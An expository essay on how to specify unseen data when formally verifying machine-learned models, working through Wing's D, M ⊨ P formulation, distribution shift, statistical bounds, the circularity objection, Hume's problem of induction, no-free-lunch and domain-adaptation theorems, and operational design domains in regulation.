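# Specifying unseen data when verifying a machine-learning model, and why the specification must itself be trusted

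## What it means to verify a model on data nobody has seen

Formal verification means proving that a program or circuit does what its designers require. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon use it on some of their hardware or software. Researchers now want similar proofs for machine-learned models, such as image classifiers and language models, which are functions that a computer fits to examples. These models are meant to handle inputs that were not among those examples, so a proof about their behaviour in use needs a statement of what those inputs may be like. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing proposed making that statement part of the verification problem.

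### Proofs about ordinary programs

The basic claim in the field is M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P", where M is the thing to verify and P is a property stated in a formal language. Suppose M is a program that takes an integer x and returns x² + 1, and let P be the property that the result is positive for every x. A tester can try a billion values of x and still leave infinitely many untried. A proof covers them all, because a square is never negative and so x² + 1 is at least 1. If the programmer had forgotten the "+ 1", P would fail at x = 0, and a verification tool would report that value as a counterexample.

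That proof is about whole numbers of any size, which most programs do not use. On a machine that stores integers in 32 bits and wraps around to negative numbers when a result is too large, M returns −2,147,479,014 for x = 46,341. The algebra was right, but the proof left out an assumption about the machine. Verifiers often make such assumptions explicit by writing E, M ⊨ P, where E describes the environment in which M runs. Here E could include the assumptions that integers have 32 bits and that callers only pass values between −46,340 and 46,340, and the property would then hold. If M is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system.

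Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound, meaning that anything it establishes about a program is true of the program's executions. They add that in practice a tool may be sound only for idealised arithmetic, or under assumptions that somebody has to check by other means.

As Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), engineers usually over-approximate the environment by letting E include more behaviours than the real environment can produce. A proof that covers this larger set also covers the real cases inside it, but verification can then produce spurious counterexamples, which are failures in situations that cannot arise. These are tolerable for a device driver. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list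 the variables to model, and they expect an over-approximate E to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice.

### Why a learned model needs a statement about data

For example, a classifier M might receive a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels from a car's camera and answer "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Its developers collected all their pictures by day. The property P that M should satisfy is hard to specify because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, which pictures contain a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with nearly the same task, telling humans from other objects.

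P cannot require the right answer on every possible picture, as it did on every input for x² + 1. Each picture consists of 12,288 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has 29,593 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static and have no right answer. Even among pictures that people can label, no realistic classifier gets every one right. So P has to allow some errors, and a permitted error rate is meaningful only relative to how often each sort of picture comes up.

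A distribution supplies those frequencies. It assigns a probability to every combination of an input X and its correct answer Y, and the error rate of M on a distribution Q is

err_Q(M) = Pr[M(X) ≠ Y], with (X, Y) drawn from Q.

Requiring a low error rate on all distributions is as strict as requiring M to make no mistakes. If M gets even one picture wrong, its error rate is 100% on the distribution that puts all its probability on that picture, so M would fail to meet even a 99% bound. Wing rejects the requirement on more practical grounds, because people build a model to work on distributions that real-world phenomena produce and nobody needs a guarantee for the others. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to state which distributions it covers.

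Wing writes the claim to be verified as D, M ⊨ P, which means that model M has property P under the assumptions about data stated in D. Wing divides the data into available data, which developers have for training and testing M, and unseen data, on which M must operate later. For a proof about how M behaves in use, the important part of D is the data specification, which states explicitly what unseen data may be like. It can be a set of inputs, a distribution, a class of distributions, or a random process that generates inputs.

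Developers commonly keep some of the available data out of training and use it only for checking. A good score on this held-out data is evidence about unseen data if all the data, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Classical learning theory builds on this i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, but *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that it rarely holds in practice. The road classifier's held-out pictures were taken in daytime, like the rest of its data, so a good score on them can show that M copes with further daytime pictures but is no evidence about its behaviour after dark.

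### What a guarantee can range over

P can range from the neighbourhood of a single picture to a whole family of distributions. In the table, ε is the permitted change in each colour value and α is the permitted error rate.

| P ranges over | Formal statement | Example for the road classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input x and its surroundings | M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε | Small changes to the colours of this one picture never alter the answer |
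| A set S of inputs | M(x) is an acceptable answer for every x in S | Every picture that a given simulator can draw of a pedestrian ahead gets the answer "pedestrian" |
| One distribution Q | err_Q(M) ≤ α | M errs on at most 1% of daytime pictures from one city |
| A class 𝒬 of distributions | err_Q(M) ≤ α for every Q in 𝒬 | The 1% bound holds for every mixture of day and night pictures |

Most proofs about neural networks belong to the first two rows. Urban and Miné show how one standard method works, for a network that should give a positive output on every input within fixed bounds. The verifier writes the network as a list of constraints and adds the opposite of the property:

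- l ≤ x₀ ≤ u (the input lies within the bounds)
- x̂ᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁xᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ (each layer takes weighted sums of the previous one)
- xᵢ = max(0, x̂ᵢ) (hidden layers replace negative values by zero)
- xₙ ≤ 0 (the output is not positive)

A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input in the box from l to u. The data specification appears only in the first constraint. The others describe M and P, so even a perfect solver proves nothing about inputs outside the box.

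How well a box of this kind describes the data depends on the task. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems on which researchers compare their tools. One family, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Early proofs on these networks took hours, and in one case over two days; the competition now allows 116 seconds per property. The networks take five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and an engineer can sensibly write down a range for each. But nobody can describe "a road by day" with one range for each of 12,288 colour values, so image benchmarks mostly use small ranges around single pictures. The competition's traffic-sign problems start from three randomly chosen test pictures for each of three networks and let every colour value move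 by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, which is far less than nightfall changes a picture.

Checkers usually verify an error rate on a distribution by another method, statistical certification. They draw random samples and bound the probability of failure at a stated confidence. Suppose the developers draw 299 pictures independently from Q and M answers all of them correctly. If M's true error rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no errors would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. The developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that M's error rate on Q is below 1%. They do not need access to the inside of the network, and the number of samples required does not grow with its size.

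The result is weaker than a proof in two ways. It permits failures, perhaps disastrous ones, as long as they are rare, and the sample itself may have been a lucky one. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that such guarantees rest on assumed input distributions and cope badly when the distribution shifts. Proofs don't escape that dependence, since they need assumptions about the environment as well. A proof removes the luck of the draw, and what remains is conditional on D. (Proofs about distributions are possible too. If someone writes Q down as an explicit formula, a tool can sometimes calculate a bound on the error rate without any sampling.)

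Anyone can check the claim "M fails on at most 5% of cases" on a finite test set by counting. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) separates that check from the same claim about the true distribution, which people usually know only through repeated, independent samples. Whether the samples really come from Q is a further question. For the road classifier, 299 daytime pictures support a valid certificate for daytime pictures, but nothing in the calculation shows that the certificate doesn't cover driving in general.

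Guarantees over a class of distributions come closest to what users want, but they need an argument that connects the members of the class. For mixtures of day and night pictures, the argument is easy. If a fraction w of the pictures comes from the night, the error rate is (1 − w) · err_day(M) + w · err_night(M), which never exceeds the larger of the two rates, so bounding both rates bounds the error on every mixture. Other classes are harder to define. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) defines the class as every distribution that results from a set of admissible changes to the process behind the data, so the difficulty becomes deciding which changes are admissible. Wing's example is a recruiting tool that should be fair on one population of applicants and on every "similar" one, which requires a formal definition of "similar".

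### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the available data and the deployment distribution, which is the true but unknown distribution of the data M is used on. The probability of an input x with answer y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

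In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Suppose the road classifier errs on 2% of day pictures and 30% of night pictures. If 40% of the driving happens at night, its error rate in use is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%, compared with 2% on the held-out data.

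Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, changes how often each answer occurs, p(y), but leaves the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), the same. For example, pedestrians may look as they did before but appear in more pictures, perhaps because the car now drives past a school. If M misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other pictures, its error rate rises from 1.45% to 3.7% when the share of pictures with pedestrians rises from 5% to 30%.

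Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x). For example, a new rule might count people on electric scooters as pedestrians when the old one did not. The pictures stay the same but some of the right answers change, so nobody can detect this shift from the pictures alone.

These kinds of shift can overlap. If every picture has exactly one undisputed answer, the extra pedestrians near the school fit the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes this overlap and removes it by counting a change as covariate shift only if p(x | y) changes too. Shifts also occur together, as *Drift Happens* (2026) points out. Nightfall changes p(x), but it also changes p(y | x) for almost black pictures, which probably mean a covered lens by day but may hide a pedestrian at night.

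The most accurate of the competition's traffic-sign networks, trained on German signs, classifies 96.45% of German test pictures correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones. Some of that gap may come from the mix of signs, because the Belgian and Chinese collections share only 23 and 15 classes with the German one. All the robustness problems for these networks start from German pictures, so a verifier could solve every one of them without revealing anything about the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese pictures.

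### What Wing left open

Wing presented D, M ⊨ P as a research programme made up mostly of questions. Several concern the available data, including how much of it a given property requires and whether more data, which generally makes a model more accurate, also makes it fairer or more robust. In the longer version of *Trustworthy AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, Wing also asks whether developers should divide their data differently when they care about several properties at once.

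Unseen data raise harder questions. A normal distribution needs only a mean and a variance, but large real-world datasets may fit no common statistical model, or may need thousands of parameters. Wing also asks how the specification of unseen data relates to that of the data used to build M, and how tools built for discrete logic could work over distributions. It is also unclear what should count as a counterexample. One wrong answer refutes a claim that M is right on every picture in a set, but not a claim that M errs on at most 1% of them. When a check fails, developers still have to decide whether to repair the model, amend the property or collect new data. Five years later, in a lecture also titled *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2025) still stated the problem as D, M ⊨ P and repeated many of these questions.

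Wing asks how anyone can trust the specification of the unseen data D when its assumptions may be the same ones used to build the model M.

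## The circularity argument and the objections to it

In a short passage of *Trustworthy AI*, Wing asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?" Wing calls this a "seemingly logical deadlock" and compares it to the need to trust E and P in ordinary verification. Wing suggests either validating D by other means, such as statistical tests, or starting from a specification small enough to check by hand and refining it step by step.

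Wing asks a question here and does not set out an argument. Written out in full, the argument might run as follows.

1. A data specification D describes inputs that nobody has seen yet, so it goes beyond the available data.
2. The available data alone do not settle what lies beyond them, so whoever writes D has to add assumptions.
3. The grounds for those assumptions are the grounds on which the developers built M.
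4. If D and M rest on the same grounds, one mistake can spoil both, and checking M against D will not expose it.
5. A proof that M has property P under D therefore gives little independent support to the claim that M will have P in use.

The proof may be valid, but anyone who relies on it for a car on a real road also needs D to be true. The only reason to believe D may be that the developers already believed it when they trained M.

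Even the claim that D goes beyond the available data has exceptions. A specification that covers every input M could receive, as "all 32-bit integers" does for a program, involves no prediction about which inputs will occur, so it cannot turn out wrong. Engineers can come close to such a specification for the aircraft networks with five inputs. For the road classifier, it would have to include every possible image, even television static.

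### What D and M can have in common

"The same grounds" is vague. D and M may share an assumption, a dataset or a kind of model, and each leads to different mistakes.

They most often share the i.i.d. assumption. Developers rely on it when they train M to make few errors on the available pictures and expect few errors later, and again when they treat held-out pictures as a sample of what cars will meet. If the traffic changes after release, both expectations fail for the same reason.

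A shared dataset can make the certificate misleading even when the i.i.d. assumption is true. Suppose the people who labelled the road pictures regularly overlooked wheelchair users, so M learns to answer "no pedestrian" for them. If D takes its correct answers from the same labels, the certificate counts some of M's worst mistakes as correct.

The specification can be the same kind of model as the one being verified. Suppose a lender predicts repayment with a straight-line formula in income and checks the formula against a population model, a program that generates imaginary applicants. The program also assumes that repayment rises with income in a straight line. If real repayment levels off at high incomes, the formula is wrong about high earners, but the check won't reveal the error because the program generates no applicants whose repayment levels off.

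The remedies also differ. New labellers would find the wheelchair users, but they could not show that next year's traffic will resemble this year's. A more flexible population model would remove the straight line, but if the lender fits it to the same records, it will repeat any errors in them.

### A valid bound that is false in use

The road classifier shows how much a shared gap can matter. Suppose M errs on 2% of day pictures and 40% of night pictures, and D covers only the day. If 10% of the pictures in use come from the night, the true error rate in use is

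0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

The developers do not know these figures. They have 10,000 held-out day pictures, and M gets 200 of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, turns this count into a guarantee. If n pictures come independently from a distribution Q, the probability that the observed error rate falls short of the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for t gives, with 95% confidence,

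err_Q(M) ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n) = 2% + √(3.00 / 20,000) ≈ 3.2%.

This held-out bound is valid under D. The 95% means that at most one random sample in twenty would give a bound below M's true daytime error rate. The bound is false for M in use, because the true error rate there is 5.8%, nearly twice as high. Any share of night pictures above about one in 31 makes it false.

Better statistics would tighten the bound for daytime pictures but move it further from the true error rate for driving in general. With a million day pictures and the same observed error rate, the bound would fall to about 2.1%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends the test set bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities in place of Hoeffding's approximation. It would give about 2.25% for the original 10,000 pictures.

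### Checking takes fewer assumptions than learning

An obvious objection is that checking a model requires much less than building one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains what a standard learning method, empirical risk minimisation, needs. The method starts from a class F of candidate classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the n training examples. Its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is 18.6 percentage points. Because the bound is relative to the best candidate in F, the method will not find a good classifier if F doesn't contain one. Choosing F therefore amounts to assuming that it contains a good classifier.

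The held-out bound needs no such assumption. It has the same form whether M is a neural network, a list of rules or a coin toss. It can also expose a bad choice by the learner. A classifier that gives every new picture the answer of the most similar training picture makes no errors at all on its training set, as long as no two identical pictures carry different answers. Its score on held-out pictures shows how much of that success was memory. (The developers must have fixed M before looking at the held-out data. If they tried 1,000 versions and kept the one with the best held-out score, the bound of 3.2% would have to rise to about 4.2%.)

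So it is too strong to claim that D needs all the assumptions that went into M. But D still needs the assumption that past and future observations are i.i.d., which is the one that failed on the road. *The State of Tight Bounds* stresses that bounds of this type hold only under that assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation depends on it too. A held-out check gives independent evidence against memorisation, a poor choice of F and mistakes in the training code. It gives none against a shift in the data, so the circularity argument still holds there.

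### The use of a conditional result

Another objection is that "if D, then P" is worth knowing even when nobody has established D. The car's manufacturer could make D true by switching M off after dark. Stating D explicitly also lets people challenge it. Someone who runs night buses can see, even if they know nothing about neural networks, that a certificate for day pictures is of little use to them. Wing gives this openness to challenge as a reason for including D in the formula.

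How useful the conditional is depends on how its condition is worded. If D is "the pictures that M classifies correctly", then M's error rate under D is zero by definition, and the result is uninformative. "Pictures that resemble the training data" is less absurd, but a driver can't tell from it whether a snowy afternoon qualifies. Anyone with a clock and an almanac can check "pictures taken between sunrise and sunset" without consulting M or its developers.

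The objection does not refute the circularity argument's conclusion about the support for P in use. Anyone who wants to conclude P, rather than "if D, then P", still needs a reason to believe D. But the objection does show that a proof can be worth having before anyone has that reason, as long as people outside the development team can recognise when D fails.

### Evidence that M never used

The strongest objection is to the premise of shared grounds. D can rest on evidence that played no part in building M. For example, astronomers can calculate when the sun will set at any place on any date, and a car company's trip records show when its customers drive. From these two sources, without any pictures, the developers could work out that about 10% of the driving happens after dark, and so know that a specification limited to daytime is wrong for these cars.

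The developers could instead specify a mixture of 90% day and 10% night pictures, and collect 1,000 labelled night pictures. Suppose M gets 400 of these wrong. If the developers accept a 2.5% risk that each bound is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error rate at 3.4% by day and 44.3% by night. The bound for the mixture is 0.9 × 3.4% + 0.1 × 44.3% ≈ 7.5%, with 95% confidence. This is higher than the 3.2% bound, but it holds, since the actual error rate is 5.8%.

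Other fields have their own sources of this kind. The lender's records cover only people who applied for a loan in the past, whereas a census counts everybody. Comparing the two would show, for example, that the records contain hardly anyone over 70. However, the census describes all residents, not just those who will apply. Later data, such as pictures from the months after training ended, can also help by showing whether the roads have changed so far.

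The reply to this objection is that all such evidence needs assumptions of its own. Trip records describe last year's driving, and the census takers may have missed people. Defending these assumptions requires further evidence, which needs its own assumptions, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this regress but add that it soon reaches assumptions that nobody arrived at by machine learning. The remaining problem is the general one of justifying any conclusion about the unobserved.

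That reply seems to me—or rather, to anyone who applies the same standard elsewhere—too weak to save the premise.

Evidence can rest on assumptions and still be independent of M, as long as its errors have different causes from M's. An error in the trip records, for example, is not especially likely to coincide with an error in M. But sunset times and trip records determine only the share of night pictures. They give no information about snow, new road signs or mistaken labels, so on those points D may still rest on the same grounds as M. Developers commonly use the same grounds for both, a habit they can change one piece at a time.

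### Wing's comparison with ordinary verification

In the ordinary task E, M ⊨ P, verifiers also have to assume that the environment E and the property P are correct, and they revise them when they find a mistake. Wing's comparison is right in that no proof can establish its own assumptions. Even in ordinary verification, the program and E can rest on shared grounds. A programmer who forgets, while writing the program for x² + 1, that 32-bit integers wrap around will probably forget it again while writing E. The proof will then succeed even though the program can return negative numbers.

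The comparison is weaker when we consider where the description comes from. A verifier can look up how the operating system around a device driver behaves, because other people wrote and documented it. No one designs or documents next year's traffic in advance, and the developers' best evidence about it is often the data they used to train M.

Engineers usually make E safe by over-approximating it. This works for sets of inputs but not for a single distribution, because its probabilities must add up to one. If the developers add pictures of empty motorways, on which M never errs, until they make up half of D, M's error rate under D falls from 2% to 1%. D now includes more situations and the guarantee looks better, but M is no safer near a school. The developers could enlarge a class of distributions instead, but they would have to decide where to stop.

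A program can enforce parts of E by rejecting values outside the permitted range. A car can refuse to use M after dark, but no single picture can violate an assumption about how often pedestrians appear. Finally, in ordinary verification people write P separately from E. But an error rate is measured against correct answers, which for the road classifier come from the same human labels that went into D. Faulty labels therefore corrupt both the requirement and the description of the data.

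### Hume's problem of induction

The premise that available data do not settle what lies beyond them goes back at least to David Hume, who argued for it in 1739. Henderson reconstructs the argument in *The Problem of Induction*. People who have always found bread nourishing expect the next loaf to nourish them, assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, according to Hume, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

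Hume's principle has a precise counterpart in probability theory, called exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their joint probability, which Henderson describes as a natural way to formalise the idea that the past resembles the future. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The i.i.d. assumption in D is therefore closely related to Hume's principle, but it is specific enough that people can find out it is false. If all the early pictures were taken by day and some later ones at night, order does matter, and the time stamps are enough to show it.

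Hume's argument applies to every expectation about the unobserved, including sunsets and trip records. Someone who rejects D for Hume's reasons would also have to reject the calculations behind every bridge. The circularity argument is the narrower objection that developers count the same evidence twice, and it applies even if learning from experience is perfectly reasonable.

Henderson also distinguishes two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument relies on a premise that nobody could know without already knowing the conclusion. Developers would make this error if they defended D by citing M's low error rate in use. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable, as when developers argue that their data have been stable so far, so will stay stable. Some philosophers accept rule-circular arguments as a consistency check on beliefs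 people already hold.

The standard worry is that bad rules can pass such a check too. The rule of expecting the opposite of past experience supports itself, because it has usually failed and so, applied to its own record, implies that it will now succeed. Certificates from shared data have a similar weakness. If one team had only day pictures and another had only night pictures, each could certify an error rate of 2% on its own kind of data. Both certificates would be correct, but a buyer could not tell from either which model suits the road.

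### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 formalize the point about going beyond the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner knows which of six kinds are tasty and has to predict the other two. Each of those can be tasty or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one outcome, exactly one right in two, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four, every learner's error rate is therefore 50%.

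Wolpert's general result is similar. When all possible relations between inputs and answers are weighted equally, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half on inputs outside the training set. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the best score on held-out data, has no more formal justification than picking the one with the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly argues that when two scientists choose hypotheses in different ways, there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's choice to the other's. This would undermine both learning itself and the use of held-out data as a guide.

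Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion. They argue that weighting all relations equally means assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything from examples, and that Wolpert has not justified this assumption. They show that, under the i.i.d. assumption alone, scoring m algorithms on the held-out half of n examples and choosing the one with the best score gives an expected error rate at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best algorithm. For 100 algorithms and 20,000 examples, that is 1.5 percentage points. By the same mathematics, choosing the one with the worst score leads towards the worst algorithm.

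A weaker statement holds without the equal weighting. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning can succeed only if one excludes some of the possible cases. This supports the premise that D needs assumptions, but it does not show that they must be the assumptions behind M, or how often such situations occur in practice.

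The theorems also don't affect the held-out bound. If all relations were weighted equally, as Wolpert assumes, M would be wrong on about half of all new pictures, and a test on 10,000 fresh draws from the right distribution would reveal that error rate.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a problem closer to that of the road classifier. A learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution, such as day pictures, and unlabelled examples from a target distribution, such as night pictures. It has to produce a classifier that does well on the target. The theorems concern three assumptions that might guarantee success, given a class H of candidate classifiers:

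- Covariate shift: p(y | x) is the same in the source and the target.
- Similar inputs: the distance d = 2 · sup |source(A) − target(A)| is small, where A ranges over the regions in which two classifiers from H disagree.
- A good joint classifier: some h in H makes err_source(h) + err_target(h) small.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint classifier are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition is enough alone, even if covariate shift is also assumed. With only one of them, for any learner and any number of examples, there is a target on which the learner's classifier has at least a one-half probability of being wrong at least half the time.

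For similar inputs, the construction places 2,000 points along a line and assigns them alternately to the source and the target. Every interval contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the inputs look alike. All source points have the answer 0, while the target points either all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both distributions. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its classifier's two error rates on the target add up to 100%, and one of them must be at least 50%.

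The theorem is about learners, but the same pair of cases also limits what a checker can establish. Given M, any number of labelled source points and any number of unlabelled target points, a checker cannot state a bound below 50% on M's target error that is correct in both cases. A checker can use unlabelled night pictures to discover that D omits night scenes, but would need further assumptions to determine how badly M performs on them.

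Developers often try to carry evidence over from the source to the target by giving more weight to the source examples that look like the target. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can greatly reduce a classifier's error on the target or greatly increase it. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the target covers only those above 0.9, and each classifier answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. In the source, the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best threshold for the whole source is 0.7, and reweighting moves it up to 1. The developers' data look the same whether the target's correct answers are 1, as they are in that region of the source, or have changed to 0. Reweighting cuts the error on the target from 100% to almost nothing if the answers are 1, but raises it from nothing to almost 100% if they are 0.

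Later results support the same conclusion. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be unlabelled. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample to the popular hope that a deep network will do well on the target if it does well on the source and represents source and target inputs alike.

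The 2010 theorems do not apply once the learner has labelled examples from the target, which is why 1,000 labelled night pictures were enough for the bound of 44.3%. They also describe worst cases. Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice and call for assumptions that would explain when it does. Such assumptions should be precise enough for mathematics and strong enough for a guarantee, and an expert on the task should be able to judge how far they hold. In 2010, the researchers' impression was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements.

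## Permitted inputs and nearby distributions written down by hand

Assumptions about unseen data are easiest for an expert to judge when a person has written them in familiar terms, such as speeds, hours of daylight or shares of drivers. Some handwritten specifications define a set of inputs that M may receive. Others start from a distribution the developers already have and let the deployment distribution differ from it by a stated amount.

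### Ranges, norm balls and semantic changes

The simplest set gives every input its own range, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, as engineers do for the five inputs of the aircraft networks. This kind of set, called a box, ignores any connection between inputs. If one input is a car's speed, from 0 to 130 km/h, and another is its braking distance, from 0 to 100 metres, the box includes a car that stops from 130 km/h within two metres. A verifier may then report counterexamples that could never occur. Urban and Miné describe a similar problem in the analysis of ordinary programs. Linear inequalities between variables exclude more of the impossible combinations than separate ranges do, but they take much more computation.

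For pictures, people usually write a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a known input x:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single colour value. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Changing all 12,288 colour values of a road picture by 5 gives a distance of 5 for p = ∞ and about 554 for p = 2, while turning one black pixel white gives 255 and about 442.

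Requiring the same answer throughout a ball makes sense only if the right answer is the same throughout, which limits ε. Suppose a picture with a pedestrian and a picture without one are averaged pixel by pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the average is within 128 of both pictures for p = ∞. If ε is 128, M would have to answer both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" on the average, which is impossible. Halving the brightness of a picture already changes its white parts by 127 or 128, so a ball wide enough to include that much darkening is too wide for any useful classifier.

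A semantic change avoids this problem by moving all the colour values together. Someone writes a function g that alters a picture according to a few parameters θ, and the specification becomes

S(x) = {g(x, θ) : θ in Θ}.

For darkening, g multiplies every colour value by a number s between 0.5 and 1. For rotation, it turns the picture by up to, for example, 10 degrees either way. The darkened versions of one picture form a line segment in a space of 12,288 dimensions, so the set includes a large change but excludes random noise like television static. Darkening also fits the solver's list of constraints, because the verifier can replace the range for each colour value with x₀ = s · x and leave s as the only unknown input.

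In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing considers such changes more interesting than norm balls and adds that the right set of changes depends on the task. A model that finds cars on the road should give the same answer when a car has a dent in its side, but a model that inspects new cars in a factory should give a different answer when a car is dented.

Whoever writes g has to think of everything that changes. Multiplying all colours by 0.5 also halves the brightness of headlights and street lamps, which are the brightest things in view at night, so the darkened day pictures may contain nothing that looks like a real night. Researchers also learn g from examples, which brings data back into the specification. All the sets built around known pictures also omit roads that look unlike any road in the available data.

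A successful proof also doesn't show that ε was the right size. Urban and Miné describe a method by Bastani and colleagues that searches for the closest input on which a network gives a wrong answer. Developers could use such a search to pick a ball just small enough for M to pass, but then ε would be based on M's own behavior. It would be better to choose ε by measuring how much the camera sensor's output varies between two shots of the same scene.

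### Conditions of use

Safety engineers don't mention pixels when they describe the situations in which a car may drive itself. They describe its operational design domain, the operating conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. These can include restrictions on weather, place, time of day and traffic. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, takes this definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a fixed hierarchy of conditions so that such descriptions can be compared.

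Recent regulation also uses this idea. A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft would have required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft contained no numerical performance requirements. The adopted rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

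For the road classifier, an operational design domain might be "streets in Lyon with a limit of 50 km/h, between sunrise and sunset, without snow or fog". A driver or an inspector can tell whether a trip satisfies it. But to use it as a data specification, developers also have to specify which pictures the camera can take under those conditions, and they usually do that by collecting pictures. The specification then depends on collected data again, although the written conditions show where and when to collect it.

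The list of conditions also leaves out how often each one occurs. As with mixtures of day and night pictures, developers can deal with this by bounding the error rate for each combination separately. Suppose the domain distinguishes five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six of road and five of traffic, giving 600 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that M's error rate is below 1% in all of them, the developers could test 935 random pictures from each, or 561,000 altogether, and M would have to get every one right. The result would then hold for any mixture of the 600 combinations, provided that the distribution of pictures within each combination, such as rain by day on a busy main road, stays the same.

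The conditions also interact. A car might be fit to drive at 50 km/h and fit to drive in heavy rain, but not fit to do both at once. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to amend the draft rules, therefore mentions dependencies between the values of conditions as well as between the conditions themselves.

Aviation has the same difficulty translating operating conditions into data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting guidelines under which developers define an operational design domain for each learned component and use it to manage their data. But *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) finds that the guidelines give no guidance on the definition's format. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA also offers only limited help with translating assumptions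 about the whole system into requirements for the learned component.

### The setting of use in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, as far as the purpose requires. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must have data practices that cover their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and any gaps that prevent compliance.

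A provider who writes those assumptions down has part of a data specification, but Article 10 doesn't require the rest. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and it regulates the data sets a provider has, not the range of unseen data over which a guarantee should hold. These paragraphs also don't require the test data to come from a different source than the training data, so a lender could split one set of records into training and test data and meet the requirement with both.

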